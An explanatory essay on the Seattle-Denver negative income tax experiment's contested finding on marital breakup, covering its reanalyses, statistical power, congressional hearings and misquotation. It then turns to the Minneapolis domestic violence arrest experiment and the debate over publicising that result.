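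A wife on an NIT plan had a strong reason to stay in the study if her marriage ended. Suppose she has two children and no earnings, her husband earns $6,000 a year, and their plan has a $4,800 guarantee and a 50 percent tax rate. The couple receives $1,800 a year. If he leaves, her guarantee is $4,200, and she can collect all of it because she has no earnings. A wife in the control group who separated got nothing extra for continuing the interviews, and earlier research had linked dropping out to stressful events such as illness, moving and marital breakup. The researchers would therefore tend to record the breakups in the treatment group and miss some in the control group.

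Nobody knew how many of the couples who left the experiment had separated. Cain and Wissoker assumed that the dissolution rate was 25 percent higher among control couples who left than among those who stayed. For couples on NIT plans who left, they assumed a rate 50 percent lower.

The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Start with a rate of 5 percent a year for the controls who stayed and 5.7 percent for the couples on cash alone who stayed, which gives the ratio of 1.14. The assumed rates for those who left are 6.25 percent for controls and 2.85 percent for couples on cash. The averages are then:

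- Controls: 0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 6.25 = 5.25 percent
- Cash alone: 0.88 × 5.7 + 0.12 × 2.85 = 5.36 percent

The new ratio is 5.36 ÷ 5.25, or 1.02. Cain and Wissoker's own adjustment gives 1.05 because they applied the assumed rates only to the years they could not observe. For a couple that left after two years of a three-year plan, only the third year is missing, but the hand calculation treats all three as missing. If the couples who left had missed half of their time in the study on average, the same arithmetic would give 1.08. Cain and Wissoker also adjusted each ethnic group separately, which the hand calculation does not do.

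The direction of this adjustment is plausible, but its size is a guess. Groeneveld, Hannan and Tuma also considered attrition and thought a reasonable correction would be about 5 percent for white couples and 10 percent for Black couples. Those corrections would lower their five-year ratios to about 1.45 and 1.41. Attrition can account for most of a 14 percent increase, but not for an increase of more than 50 percent.

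Attrition also created a problem in the control group. The organizers chose which control couples to follow for five years only after the trial was under way. Couples who had already left could not be chosen, so all the early dropouts counted as three-year controls. According to Cain and Wissoker, 24.2 percent of the three-year controls left within three years, while only 9.5 percent of the five-year controls left within five. Comparing five-year treatment couples with five-year controls would therefore compare an ordinary group with an unusually stable one. Cain and Wissoker avoided this by combining all the controls.

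### Breakups that came early

The original researchers assumed that a guaranteed income raised the rate of marital breakup by the same proportion throughout the trial. Cain and Wissoker thought it more likely that the payments made some couples separate sooner. If the payments stopped after the third year, a wife who planned to leave in the fourth had a reason to leave in the third. The trial would then record a breakup that would have happened anyway, but miss the separation of a similar control couple because it happened after the interviews ended. A new programme might also prompt separations among couples who had been unhappy for years, and the rate would fall once those couples parted.

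To test this, they let each group's rate rise or fall over time. The rate for controls fell by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 14.3 percent for couples on cash alone and 20.7 percent for couples with cash and training. They then used these trends to project the share of couples whose marriages would have ended after three, five and seven years. For cash alone, the ratios of the treatment group's share to the control group's share were:

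| Time since the start | Without attrition adjustment | With attrition adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| 5 years | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| 7 years | 0.97 | 0.86 |

On these figures, a guaranteed income slightly increases breakups at first and later reduces them. The effect of cash and training together also shrinks, to an attrition-adjusted ratio of 1.06 after five years.

This is the least secure part of the reanalysis. Only about 30 percent of the couples were in the trial for five years and only 6 percent for seven. By the start of the seventh year, just 30 control couples and 46 couples on cash alone remained, so the seven-year projection depends heavily on the equation used to make it. The differences between the groups' trends are statistically significant only at the 13 percent level. Groeneveld, Hannan and Tuma had also tried models in which the effect varied over time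 and found no significant variation. When Cain and Wissoker revised their model later in 1988, the ratios without the attrition adjustment became 1.22, 1.10 and 1.01.

The revised model did not fully explain the results for the least generous plans either. With a constant rate, Cain and Wissoker found ratios of 1.33 for the lowest cash-only guarantee, 1.13 for the middle one and 0.84 for the highest. Early breakups were most common on the lowest plans, and the differences largely disappeared after seven years, but Cain and Wissoker had no good explanation for that timing. They also found that marriages were more likely to end when the couple's expected payment was higher, and possibly less likely to end when the wife could expect more money after separating. Economists would predict the opposite in both cases. Cain and Wissoker suggested that job losses might explain the first result, since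 a husband who loses his job receives a larger payment and may also be more likely to separate.

### Separations that did not last

The original analysis counted a couple's first separation, even if they got back together. Of 624 wives who separated and stayed in the study, 184 returned to their husbands and another 83 remarried.

The trial was also more likely to record short separations in the treatment group than in the control group. Researchers interviewed every family about every four months, but families on NIT plans also reported their marital status each month, and a separation generally raised their payments. The wife or husband had to sign a statement that the separation was permanent, but the separation could last as little as a month. A control couple who separated for six weeks between interviews might never mention it.

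Cain and Wissoker therefore estimated the share of time that wives spent apart from their original husbands. Compared with controls, this share was about 5 percent lower for wives who received cash alone, a difference too small to mean much, and 40 percent higher for wives who received cash and training. They did not adjust these figures for attrition or for changes over time, and there were too few second separations to study properly. Even so, the figures give little support to the idea that cash alone kept couples apart, though they leave some doubt about cash combined with training.

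### How large an effect could the trial detect?

Cain and Wissoker's ratio for cash alone was not statistically significant. That matters only if the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect, and a rough power calculation suggests it did not.

Suppose that 20 percent of control couples separate within three years, which is about the average for the three ethnic groups. With 518 couples on cash alone and 606 controls, the standard error of the difference between the groups is:

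√(0.20 × 0.80 × (1/518 + 1/606)) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points

The standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one trial to another. For a result to be statistically significant, the observed difference must be at least about 1.96 standard errors. For the trial to have an 80 percent chance of getting such a result, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 6.7 percentage points. The trial could therefore reliably detect an increase from 20 to about 27 percent of couples. This increase of a third corresponds to a ratio of dissolution rates of about 1.4.

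If the true ratio was 1.14, 22.5 percent of the couples on cash would have separated within three years. A trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in six. The designers would have needed more than 4,000 couples in each group to detect the difference reliably, but the whole experiment had about 4,800 families, including single parents.

By the same arithmetic, the 2.5-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a small reduction in breakups to an increase of about 7 points. Cain and Wissoker wrote that their work clearly rejected the original estimates of 40 to 60 percent. For cash alone, a 60 percent increase in the dissolution rate does look very unlikely, but a 40 percent increase is just within the margin of error unless their attrition adjustment is right. They were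 more cautious in the revised paper, where they noted that only about 700 families with children had been followed for five years, and that this was probably too few.

Small samples also weaken the original finding. When a group is small, only a large estimate can be statistically significant, so significant estimates tend to exaggerate the true effect. The original researchers emphasized the two significant ratios among the six in their main results, which made exaggeration more likely.

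### The dispute continued

Other researchers had already analysed the same data and reached the original conclusion. In *The Effects of Experimental Negative Income Tax Programs on Marital Dissolution*, Keeley (1987) also found a sizeable increase in breakups. The paper used an economic model in which extra income from sources other than work makes a marriage more stable, while a cut in take-home pay per hour makes it less stable. An NIT both adds income and cuts take-home pay per hour. This could help explain why the least generous plans looked worst, since they reduced the reward for work without adding much income.

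In 1990 the *American Journal of Sociology* published Cain and Wissoker's reanalysis with a reply from Hannan and Tuma, who defended their conclusion. The exchange did not settle the matter because both teams had the same records, and neither could determine from them how many of the missing couples had separated or what would have happened under a permanent programme. Another analysis could change the assumptions about these things, but testing them would require new data.

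### Was the effect only in Seattle?

All of these researchers had combined Seattle and Denver. Riddell and Riddell separated them in 2025 because Seattle had failed their balance test. They counted a couple as having split if the partners separated at least once during the experiment. They also ran the same analysis for Winnipeg:

| Site | Couples | Control couples who split | Effect of treatment | Standard error |
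|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 1,121 | 21.2% | +6.8 points | 2.6 |
| Denver | 1,461 | 27.4% | +1.5 points | 2.5 |
| Seattle and Denver | 2,582 | 24.4% | +3.8 points | 1.8 |
| Winnipeg | 821 | 24.6% | −1.6 points | 2.6 |

The combined increase of 3.8 points, or about 16 percent, is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The Seattle estimate is also significant, but those for Denver and Winnipeg are not. Riddell and Riddell concluded that the effect came entirely from Seattle, where they think random assignment failed.

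The Seattle treatment and control groups differed before the experiment began, which is good reason to distrust the comparison between them. In the nine months before anyone enrolled, men in the treatment group earned about $159 a month less than men in the control group, in a sample where men averaged $392. Their wives earned about $47 less than wives in the control group, in a sample where wives averaged $86. Families in the treatment group were also 4.4 percentage points more likely to receive welfare, which about 9 percent of the sample received. Couples with so much less money might have separated more often even without the experiment.

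Riddell and Riddell suggest that the enrolment dates were to blame. Every control family in Seattle enrolled in December 1970. The treatment families enrolled between October 1970 and October 1971, half of them in the last three months. Boeing, the aircraft maker that dominated the local economy, was laying off huge numbers of workers at the time, and unemployment in the city peaked at 14 percent in the spring and summer of 1971. Many of the treatment families therefore joined after the worst of the slump, while the controls had joined before it.

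This may be part of the explanation, but not all of it. The balance test compared both groups over the same calendar months, so the slump could not have lowered one group's earnings simply because the researchers measured them later. It would have had to change which families were still eligible or willing to join when their turn came. Before the trial, the men in the treatment group had also earned about 40 percent less than the controls but worked only about 2 percent fewer hours, and layoffs would normally reduce both. Either these men had much lower hourly wages, or something was wrong with the earnings data.

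It is also unclear which way the late enrolment would bias the number of breakups. Financial trouble might have made the treatment couples more likely to separate. But those who enrolled in the autumn of 1971 had stayed together through the worst months of the slump, while the control couples were already under observation during those months. That could have made the treatment group look more stable than it should have. The failed balance test is a reason to distrust the Seattle estimate, but it does not show that the true effect there was zero.

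The results also don't clearly show that the two cities differed. The gap between the Seattle and Denver estimates is 5.3 points, with a standard error of 3.6. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The margin of error for Denver runs from a reduction of about 3 points to an increase of about 6, which almost reaches the Seattle estimate. Denver might also have shown a smaller effect even if random assignment had worked perfectly in both cities, because all the Hispanic couples were there and the original researchers had found almost no effect for Hispanic couples on average.

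The new estimates also do not separate the effect of cash alone from that of cash with training, a distinction Cain and Wissoker had considered essential. The size of the sample suggests that it also includes couples who had access only to training. If Riddell and Riddell counted couples who dropped out as still together, the higher attrition among controls could also have inflated the estimates.

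The Winnipeg trial provides separate evidence because it offered cash without the Seattle-Denver training programme and its two groups passed the balance test. Its estimated effect was a slight reduction in breakups, with a margin of error from about a 7-point reduction to about a 3.5-point increase. An increase as large as Seattle's is therefore unlikely in Winnipeg, but a smaller one is possible.

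The Winnipeg researchers also asked couples about their marriages roughly two years into the trial. Women on the NIT plans were 12 percentage points more likely than control women to say they were happy with their marriage, and men were 7 points more likely. Before the trial, the two groups had given similar answers. Couples who were happy with their marriage at the start were also less likely to separate later, so Riddell and Riddell suggest that a guaranteed income might strengthen marriages in the long run. But only 496 women and 496 men from the 821 couples answered the question, and people who had already separated could not answer it.

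## How the marriage finding reached Congress and stayed in the welfare debate

Congress took up the marriage finding in 1978, a decade before Cain and Wissoker's reanalysis. Members had an interim result and a few technical papers, and they were considering a welfare bill whose supporters said it would keep families together.

President Carter had sent Congress that bill, the Program for Better Jobs and Income, in August 1977. It would have merged AFDC, food stamps and federal aid for poor people who were elderly, blind or disabled into one cash payment, and created about 1.4 million public jobs. The payment would have worked much like an NIT, though with a work requirement. The bill covered couples, and one of its stated goals was to promote family stability. Officials argued that it would remove the reason AFDC gave some poor fathers to leave. But if the Seattle-Denver result was right,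 a guaranteed income might lead even more couples to separate.

### From research memo to Senate hearing

More than three years passed between the first preliminary result and the first mention of it in the Senate. Most of the dates below come from GAO.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) reports a preliminary result to project staff at the federal welfare department |
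| June 1976 | An SRI memorandum on the first 18 months concludes that income maintenance increases marital breakups |
| August 1976 | A second memorandum, on 24 months, finds an increase for white and Black families but not for Hispanic families |
| May 1977 | The *American Journal of Sociology* publishes the first article |
| September 1977 | Department officials testify to the House on Carter's bill and do not mention the finding |
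| January 1978 | The department describes the finding briefly in its annual research report |
| 7 February 1978 | The head of the department mentions it to a Senate subcommittee |
| 15–17 November 1978 | The subcommittee holds hearings on welfare research, and officials discuss the finding in detail |

The SRI researchers also made their findings public at the American Sociological Association's 1977 meeting and in a second journal article in 1978. One SRI representative later told Congress that the researchers could have testified from December 1976, but "we were not asked to appear." Members of Congress depended on the department to tell them about such research, but in House hearings on four successive research budgets, its officials described what the trials had found about work and left out marriage. In February 1978 the department published an interim report on Seattle and Denver that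 covered only work, because that was the experiment's main subject.

In an audit made public that May, GAO (1981) called the department's disclosure "tardy and incomplete" and blamed weak management. The department had no procedure for passing important results to senior officials, and the junior staff who received the 1974 result were unsure whether it mattered. GAO thought the officials who testified may not have known about the finding before the hearings on the 1979 budget. The department had a motive for silence, since it had largely written Carter's bill, but GAO did not conclude that anyone had withheld the finding on purpose.

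The department replied that the result had been tentative. In 1974 SRI's lead researcher had very little confidence in it and asked for a better analysis, which took until the second half of 1976. The department argued that preliminary findings often change radically. It asked "when is a finding a finding?" and answered that nobody should act on a result until the contractor was willing to stand behind it.

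This is a good defence of officials' silence before 1976, but a poor one by September 1977, because SRI had by then issued several memoranda and published in a leading journal, so the finding met the department's own test. Officials could have told the House about the result and said that they doubted it. GAO acknowledged that early results can mislead, as the 1970 New Jersey release had shown, but pointed out that omitting them can look like selective disclosure.

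### The February hearing

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired the subcommittee considering Carter's bill. He had argued since the 1960s that welfare policy should support families, and he told the hearing that he backed the bill completely. On 6 January 1978 he had sent the department a long list of questions, including what evidence it had that the existing system broke up families.

In the transcript published by the Senate Finance Committee, Joseph Califano, the head of the department, answered partly from data and partly from "commonsense". He described the Seattle-Denver evidence as conflicting, and added that the experiment was not very large and had not aimed to study marriage. He said one of its results was that families receiving cash "broke up as much, if not more" than other families. The 1977 journal article was far more alarming, estimating that white women on the lowest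 guarantee had a 17.6 percent chance of a breakup in a year, compared with 6.2 percent for those in the control group.

Moynihan told Califano that the experiment cast real doubt, for the first time, on whether the bill would have the promised effects. Henry Aaron, the department's assistant secretary for planning, answered that the bill included jobs, which the experiment had not offered. He also thought the burden of proof should rest on those who denied that such a sensible change would help families. Moynihan replied that senators would not feel obliged to disprove the department's assumptions. Aaron had given a fair reason not to apply the Seattle-Denver numbers directly to the bill, but he had given no evidence that the bill would strengthen marriages.

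Califano's best evidence came from the welfare rolls. In states that gave AFDC to couples with an unemployed father, twice as many AFDC cases closed because of marriage or reconciliation as in the other states. Moynihan countered with work by the welfare policy scholar Gilbert Steiner, who had found no difference between the two groups of states in how often fathers deserted. Both comparisons were weak because the states differed in many other ways. The only randomized evidence was the result that the department had been slow to report.

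Senator Russell Long, chairman of the full Finance Committee, asked how many additional breakups the department had assumed when it estimated the bill's cost. It had assumed none, even though its cost model used the Seattle-Denver results for work. The model predicted, for example, that a husband with a full-time minimum-wage job would work 123 fewer hours a year once his family received the new payment. The marriage result was more doubtful than the work result, but assuming no additional breakups was also a guess, and it favoured the bill. The department could have shown the cost with and without an increase in breakups.

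### A forecast in the record

Long also placed excerpts from the 1977 journal article in the hearing record. Besides the estimates, they contained a simple forecast of what would happen if the effects lasted. Let δ be the rate at which married women separate and λ the rate at which single women marry again. If both rates stay constant, the share of women who are unmarried eventually settles at:

share unmarried = δ / (δ + λ)

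For white women in the control group, the average yearly chances were 6.2 percent for a breakup and 13.6 percent for a remarriage. At those rates, the share without a husband would eventually be 31 percent. For white women on the lowest guarantee, the chances were 17.6 and 14.4 percent, which gives a share of 55 percent. The researchers also made the calculation separately for each woman and got averages of 33 and 56 percent. On these figures, a modest guaranteed income would eventually leave most white women in such a population without a husband.

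The article warned readers not to apply this forecast to the whole country. The sample did not represent the nation, a national programme might change what people expected of marriage, and the model ignored any change in the effect over time. The last problem mattered most because if payments make unhappy couples separate sooner and the separation rate then returns to normal, the share of unmarried women rises for a while and then gradually falls back. Figures the Senate received in November suggested that something like this might have happened among white couples.

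### What the experts doubted

Later in February 1978, the department brought SRI's researchers together with outside economists, sociologists and a statistician. According to GAO, the outsiders accepted that couples with a guaranteed income had separated more often, but they could not agree on why, or on whether the same would happen elsewhere.

Harold Watts, who had helped lead the New Jersey research, thought that three to five years was a short time in the life of a marriage and that Seattle and Denver might not be typical. He also noted that the plans had not been designed to imitate the choices married people would face under a real programme. Glen Cain, who would later reanalyse the data with Wissoker, wrote in June 1978 that nobody had offered a theoretically convincing explanation. The large effect of the least generous plans was especially puzzling.

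Gary Christopherson and David Kershaw, two economists who had helped to design and run the experiment, also pointed out that Seattle-Denver was the only trial whose rules explicitly treated unmarried couples who lived together as families. If such couples separate more easily when their circumstances change, including them could help explain why the other trials had not found a clear effect. It would not make the comparison within Seattle-Denver unfair, as long as both groups contained similar numbers of these couples.

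GAO reported that experts considered the other three trials inadequate for settling the question. New Jersey had more breakups in some treatment groups, but the differences were not statistically significant. The rural trial had too few separations to study, and Gary showed no sign that payments caused them.

These were good reasons for caution about a national programme. But GAO mentions nobody who asked whether the treatment and control groups in Seattle were alike before the payments began. Riddell and Riddell raised that problem in 2025.

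### The November hearings and "we were wrong"

The subcommittee had already heard from Robert Spiegelman, who directed the research at SRI. The Senate Finance Committee's *Welfare Reform Proposals* (1978) lists him as a witness on 1 May, along with Martin Anderson, a critic of guaranteed income at the Hoover Institution. Moynihan called three days of hearings in November on welfare research alone. The Finance Committee printed a volume of background papers for these hearings, with a chapter on work and marriage in Seattle and Denver.

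By then Congress had adjourned without acting on any of the welfare bills. In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978), Moynihan said he had chosen a time when no bill was pending so that the review could be open-minded. He said the evidence from the spring suggested that a national guaranteed income might weaken families, and that the plans also appeared to reduce work substantially. "We must now be prepared to entertain the possibility that we were wrong," he wrote. He added that the policy implications might be less serious than they seemed.

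Later accounts are blunter. Remapping Debate's *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun* says Moynihan abandoned his support in 1978 and exclaimed, "We were wrong about guaranteed income!" Those words do not appear in his prepared statement. He may have used them elsewhere that year, but on the Senate record he raised only the possibility of having been wrong, and he based it on the findings about work as well as marriage. His article in *Fortune* that December had a similarly cautious title, "Some Negative Evidence About the Negative Income Tax".

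The estimates had also changed. On the first day Spiegelman gave the ratio of breakups in the treatment group to those in the control group, which GAO reprints:

| Couples | First two years | First three years | Third year only |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.85 | 1.44 | 0.89 |
| Black | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.44 |
| Hispanic | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.09 |

For white couples, the increase in separations fell from 85 percent after two years to 44 percent after three. In the third year alone, white couples with a guaranteed income separated slightly less often than the controls. For Black couples, the ratio of their separation rate to that of the controls hardly changed. Neither group's third-year ratio was statistically significant, so the figures do not prove that the effect faded for one group and lasted for the other. Still, the extra year of data cut the most striking interim result almost in half, and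 the subcommittee had these figures in November 1978.

### How the number changed as it travelled

The largest figure in circulation came from Anderson. As quoted by Cain and Wissoker, he wrote that marriage breakups among white couples with a $3,800 guarantee increased by 430 percent in the first six months. The figure covers only one ethnic group, on the lowest of three guarantees, in the earliest part of the trial.

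A percentage like this can depend on very few couples. At the control group's rate of 6.2 percent a year, about 3 of every 100 white couples would separate in six months. A 430 percent increase would raise that to about 16, so a few more or fewer separations would change the percentage a lot. Dividing the couples by three ethnic groups, three guarantees and four half-year periods also gives 36 such estimates. Some would probably look dramatic by chance even if the payments had no effect.

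Anderson also reported two-year increases of 244 percent for white couples, 169 percent for Black couples and 194 percent for Hispanic couples. SRI's two-year figures for all the plans were 85, 48 and 12 percent. Part of the gap may be because Anderson took the treatment group's rate as a percentage of the control group's and called it an increase. In the 1977 article, the yearly chance of a breakup for women on the lowest guarantee was 163 percent of the controls' chance for Black women and 187 percent for Hispanic women, which are increases of 63 and 87 percent. Anderson's 169 and 194 are close to 163 and 187. If he made this mistake, the 430 percent may really have been 330. The two-year figure for white couples does not fit as well, so this explanation is only a guess.

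Less partisan accounts also left out details. GAO's covering letter to Moynihan attributes an increase of about 44 percent to the guaranteed income plans in general. GAO's own table gives that as the three-year figure for white couples and 6 percent as the figure for Hispanic couples. The conservative writer George Gilder told Congress in 1980 that the plans had produced increases of "some sixty percent". Remapping Debate attributes a 60 percent rise to the NIT experiments as a whole, though only Seattle-Denver had found a clear increase. Each figure resembles a real estimate for some couples on some plans, but without that description, a reader would take it as the effect of any guaranteed income on any marriage.

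### The argument over aid to couples

In the 1980s critics used the finding against other welfare policies as well as the negative income tax. Anderson, Gilder and Charles Murray all wanted to cut AFDC drastically and opposed extending welfare to poor couples. Gilder warned that doing so would endanger millions of jobs and marriages. Murray wrote that, as far as anyone knew from the NIT experiment, welfare did undermine the family and "the effect is large".

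The experiment could not support such a broad claim. Couples in the control group could still get AFDC if they separated, so the trial compared an NIT with the existing welfare system. If the original estimates were right, the NIT was worse for marriages than AFDC. They did not measure how many marriages AFDC had ended, because no group in the trial lacked access to it.

The critics had a better case against extending AFDC to couples. A state that did so would create something close to the lowest NIT plans, where the original researchers had found the largest increase in breakups. Anyone who trusted those estimates had some reason to worry, although that result was also the hardest to explain.

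According to Cain and Wissoker, researchers made few serious challenges to the finding in its first decade, and it became conventional wisdom. By the 1986 conference in Boston, new analyses had found no reliable support for a large increase in family breakup, but according to the volume published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, people still frequently used the threat of it in argument.

### Did the finding steer policy?

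Steiner made the strongest claim for the finding's influence. About four years after the hearings, he concluded that the Seattle-Denver evidence "has persuaded key politicians" that a guaranteed income, at any level they thought the country could afford, was incompatible with family stability. In the original estimates, the generous plans did much less harm, so a politician who believed those estimates could still have supported a high guarantee. But the cheaper plans looked worst, and they were the only ones with much chance of passing.

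Moynihan's statement supports Steiner's view. In February Moynihan had defended the bill despite his doubts about the department's evidence, but by November he was questioning the premise behind a decade of proposals. He was also one of the few senators who knew the subject well and wanted reform. Still, Steiner was describing what politicians believed. Showing that the finding defeated a bill would require identifying members who would otherwise have voted for it, and there are none identified in Steiner's judgment or Moynihan's statement.

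The bills had serious problems apart from the marriage finding. Nixon's plan had failed twice by 1972, before anyone had results on marriage from Seattle or Denver. In 1974 the welfare department developed another guaranteed income plan, which the administration never sent to Congress. A congressional plan for tax credits and cash allowances failed that year and again in 1975. GAO found that fear that people would work less remained central throughout the decade.

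Carter's bill was in trouble almost from the start. When he announced it, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Welfare Reform* said that both Long and Al Ullman, who chaired the House committee responsible for welfare, had serious reservations. Carter had included public jobs partly to answer the concern about work, but cost then became the main issue. In questions he submitted in February 1978, which the Senate Finance Committee printed, Long recalled that the department had first tried to design a reform with no additional cost, then estimated an extra $6 billion a year. The President's budget put the figure at $13 billion and the Congressional Budget Office at $17 billion. Long asked about cost first, then work, then marriage.

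Congress's later actions also count against a decisive effect. Ullman's 1978 substitute for Carter's bill kept a guaranteed income. In 1979, after the November hearings had publicized the marriage finding, the House passed a modified version of Carter's cash plan. The plan never became law, but the House vote shows that the finding had not made every such proposal impossible. GAO judged that Congress would have considered much the same welfare proposals in the 1970s without the experiments.

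The finding probably mattered most because it removed one of the main arguments for reform. Supporters had argued that a guaranteed income would keep families together, and after 1978 opponents could cite a large federal experiment against them. This would have made an expensive and unpopular idea harder to defend. This account is an inference from the debate, and nobody has measured how many votes or supporters the idea lost because of the finding.

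The retreat from guaranteed income also made the finding harder to test. By 1981 welfare officials had no plans for another trial, partly because Congress had lost interest in such programmes. Some of the experts GAO consulted wanted more research on family stability, but without a new trial they could only argue over the old data.

The finding's influence on the major welfare laws of 1988 and 1996 is even harder to show. GAO, Steiner, and Cain and Wissoker all wrote before either law passed, so they could not report whether the finding affected them. The Family Support Act of 1988 went against what the critics had wanted, since it required every state to offer AFDC to couples with an unemployed main earner for at least part of the year. The 1996 law replaced AFDC with time-limited aid and stricter work requirements. That was closer to what Anderson, Gilder and Murray had advocated, but Congress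 could have passed it out of concern about work and long-term dependence, without believing that a guaranteed income broke up marriages. The documented influence of the finding therefore covers about ten years of argument, from 1978 to the late 1980s, and the claim that it steered policy for decades remains unproven.

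## Minneapolis: an arrest experiment repeated after the law had changed

Nobody ran a new trial to check the marriage finding from Seattle and Denver, but a police experiment in Minneapolis did lead to more trials. In 1984 its researchers reported that people arrested for minor domestic assaults were less likely to offend again. The federal government then paid for five more trials in other places. Many police departments and several states adopted arrest policies before the new results came in.

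Police had traditionally avoided arrests in domestic assault cases. In Boston, Washington and Chicago in 1966, officers under observation made arrests in 17 percent of violent misdemeanours. Psychologists recommended mediation, and by 1977 more than 70 percent of large police agencies trained officers in family crisis intervention. Women's groups wanted officers to treat an assault at home like any other crime. Nobody had good evidence about which response would prevent further violence.

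### The lottery in Minneapolis

The trial ran from March 1981 to August 1982. *The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment* (Sherman and Berk, 1984) describes how each officer carried a pad of report forms in three colours, arranged in random order. In each case that qualified, the colour of the top form determined what the officer had to do: arrest the suspect, send the suspect away for eight hours, or give advice, which could include mediation. A case qualified if the officer had good reason to believe that a minor assault had happened in the past four hours and the suspect and victim were both still there. Officers left out cases with severe injuries and those in which the victim kept demanding an arrest. Researchers then followed each case for six months through police records and interviews with victims.

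| Response | Cases assigned | Carried out as assigned | Repeat violence, police records | Repeat violence, victim interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 92 | 91 | 10% | 19% |
| Advice | 108 | 84 | 19% | 37% |
| Sent away | 114 | 83 | 24% | 33% |

Arrest had the lowest rate on both measures, but the numbers were small. With about a hundred suspects in each group, 10 and 24 percent mean roughly 10 and 24 people. In the police records, arrest did significantly better than sending the suspect away but not significantly better than advice. In the interviews, it did significantly better than advice but not significantly better than sending the suspect away. The interview measure also counted threats and damage to property as violence.

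Officers departed from the random assignment in 56 of the 314 cases, and in 45 of those they arrested a suspect assigned to another response. These departures probably do not explain the result. Officers were most likely to arrest the suspects who were hardest to handle, and counting those suspects as arrested would make arrest look less effective than it was. An intention-to-treat estimate would also understate the effect of arrest, because officers arrested about a fifth of the suspects assigned to the other two responses.

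Cases that officers never reported are harder to check. An officer could see which form came next and leave a case out. Researchers planned to ride along and watch for this, but qualifying cases were so rare that the plan failed. The arrest group was the smallest, though if all three responses were equally likely, chance would produce groups at least this uneven about three times in ten. The most plausible kind of cheating would again have made arrest look less effective by comparison, because officers who met a dangerous suspect when the form said "advise" might have arrested him and not reported the case.

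The interviews are weaker evidence. Researchers got a first interview in 205 of 330 cases (62 percent), and only 161 victims completed all twelve follow-up interviews. Victims agreed to the first interview at similar rates whatever the police had done, but those who later stopped may have had different experiences from those who continued.

Sherman and Berk concluded that, on the basis of this study alone, police should probably make an arrest in most such cases. But they wrote that it would be premature for states to require an arrest in every case, because arrest might make some kinds of suspect more violent. They also warned that Minneapolis was unusual in keeping most arrested suspects in jail overnight.

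### From one city to national policy

*The Impact of Research on Legal Policy*, a 1989 article by Sherman and Cohn, describes how Lawrence Sherman, who directed the experiment, campaigned to publicise the result. He persuaded a local public television station to film the experiment, which gave national news programmes footage to use later. He released preliminary results through the *New York Times* in April 1983, and 107 newspapers picked up the story. The final results came out on the Sunday of a holiday weekend in May 1984, when there would be less competing news, and more than 300 newspapers carried them. The Police Foundation, where Sherman was vice president for research, mailed a simplified report to some 3,000 policy makers.

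That year the US Attorney General's Task Force on Family Violence cited the experiment and urged every police chief to make arrest the preferred response. Maxwell, Garner and Fagan (2001) note in *The Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence* that the task force also called for a replication. But the task force overstated the result, writing that victims were almost two and a half times as likely to suffer another assault if the police made no arrest. That ratio compares arrest only with sending the suspect away, and it appears only in the police records. The ratio for advice in those records was 1.9, and in the interviews both ratios were below 2.

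Police policy changed quickly. Sherman and Cohn report that among 117 large-city departments that answered all three annual surveys, the share with a policy of arrest for minor domestic violence rose from 10 percent in 1984 to 30 percent in 1985 and 43 percent in 1986. By 1986, the spokespeople of 84 departments had heard of the experiment, and about 38 of them (45 percent) said it had influenced their policy. Between 1984 and 1985, 34 percent of departments whose spokespeople could correctly name the result switched to arrest, compared with 5 percent of those whose spokespeople could not. But Sherman and Cohn point out that a department that had already decided to get tough might have looked for a study to justify it.

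The movement towards arrest had begun well before the experiment. In 1976 lawyers for abused women sued the police in Oakland and New York City for failing to arrest violent men, and both departments agreed to change their policies. Oregon passed a law requiring arrest in 1977. By 1983, 28 states allowed officers to make an arrest without a warrant for a minor domestic assault they had not seen. In 1985 a woman whose husband had attacked her won a $2.6 million verdict against the police in Torrington, Connecticut, though she later settled for $1.9 million. The case frightened police chiefs, but such suits were rare. In Sherman and Cohn's 1986 survey, 5 percent of departments said they had been sued for failing to make an arrest, and 15 percent for false arrest in domestic violence cases.

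By 1992 about fifteen states required an arrest in domestic violence cases. Some would probably have passed these laws without the experiment, and nobody has isolated its effect. The experiment gave supporters of these laws a scientific argument to add to their legal and moral ones.

### The dispute over publicity

Richard Lempert, a legal scholar who edited the *Law & Society Review*, admired the study but thought Sherman had publicized it too soon. *Humility Is a Virtue* (Lempert, 1989) argued that publishing for other researchers was entirely proper and that sending a summary to police officials was defensible. But a researcher who sought mass publicity, Lempert thought, had to be confident that the result would hold up even after reporters left out the caveats. Sherman had told reporters that the findings did not justify mandatory arrest, but the publicity helped persuade some places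 to adopt it anyway.

Lempert was also troubled by the television documentary. A year before the researchers finished their analysis, the Police Foundation had released the preliminary results, partly to keep a promise to the station. The final results were much the same, but Sherman could not have known they would be.

Lempert's main concern was that all the evidence came from one city. An arrest might work differently in a city with more unemployment, or one that released suspects within an hour. If Sherman and Berk had run the trial in ten cities at once and found similar results, Lempert would not have asked for a replication. An arrest might also cause harm that the experiment had not measured, such as a lost job or a victim who became too afraid to call the police.

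The last possibility could even have produced the result in the police records. Sherman and Cohn thought this unlikely because someone other than the victim had made the call in 55 percent of the original cases. They argued that arrest would have had to stop every victim from calling again to explain the whole effect. Lempert replied that it would only have to stop enough of them that the difference would no longer be statistically significant once the missing calls were counted. A rough calculation supports this. If victims would normally have made 45 percent of the later calls too, arrest would have had to stop a little over half of those calls for the gap between arrest and sending the suspect away to lose its significance.

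Sherman and Cohn's best argument was that doing nothing also carried a risk. Police had to respond to assaults every day, and their existing methods rested on almost no evidence. If arrest worked, every month of delay would leave more people exposed to violence. Sherman and Cohn added that medical regulators did not insist on replication either, and had approved the hepatitis B vaccine after one large trial with 1,083 volunteers. Lempert answered that doctors have good reason to expect a drug to work similarly in different people, but there is less reason to expect a police policy to work similarly in different cities. He agreed that a police chief with a rule against arrest should change it, as he would himself, but he would not have made arrest mandatory.

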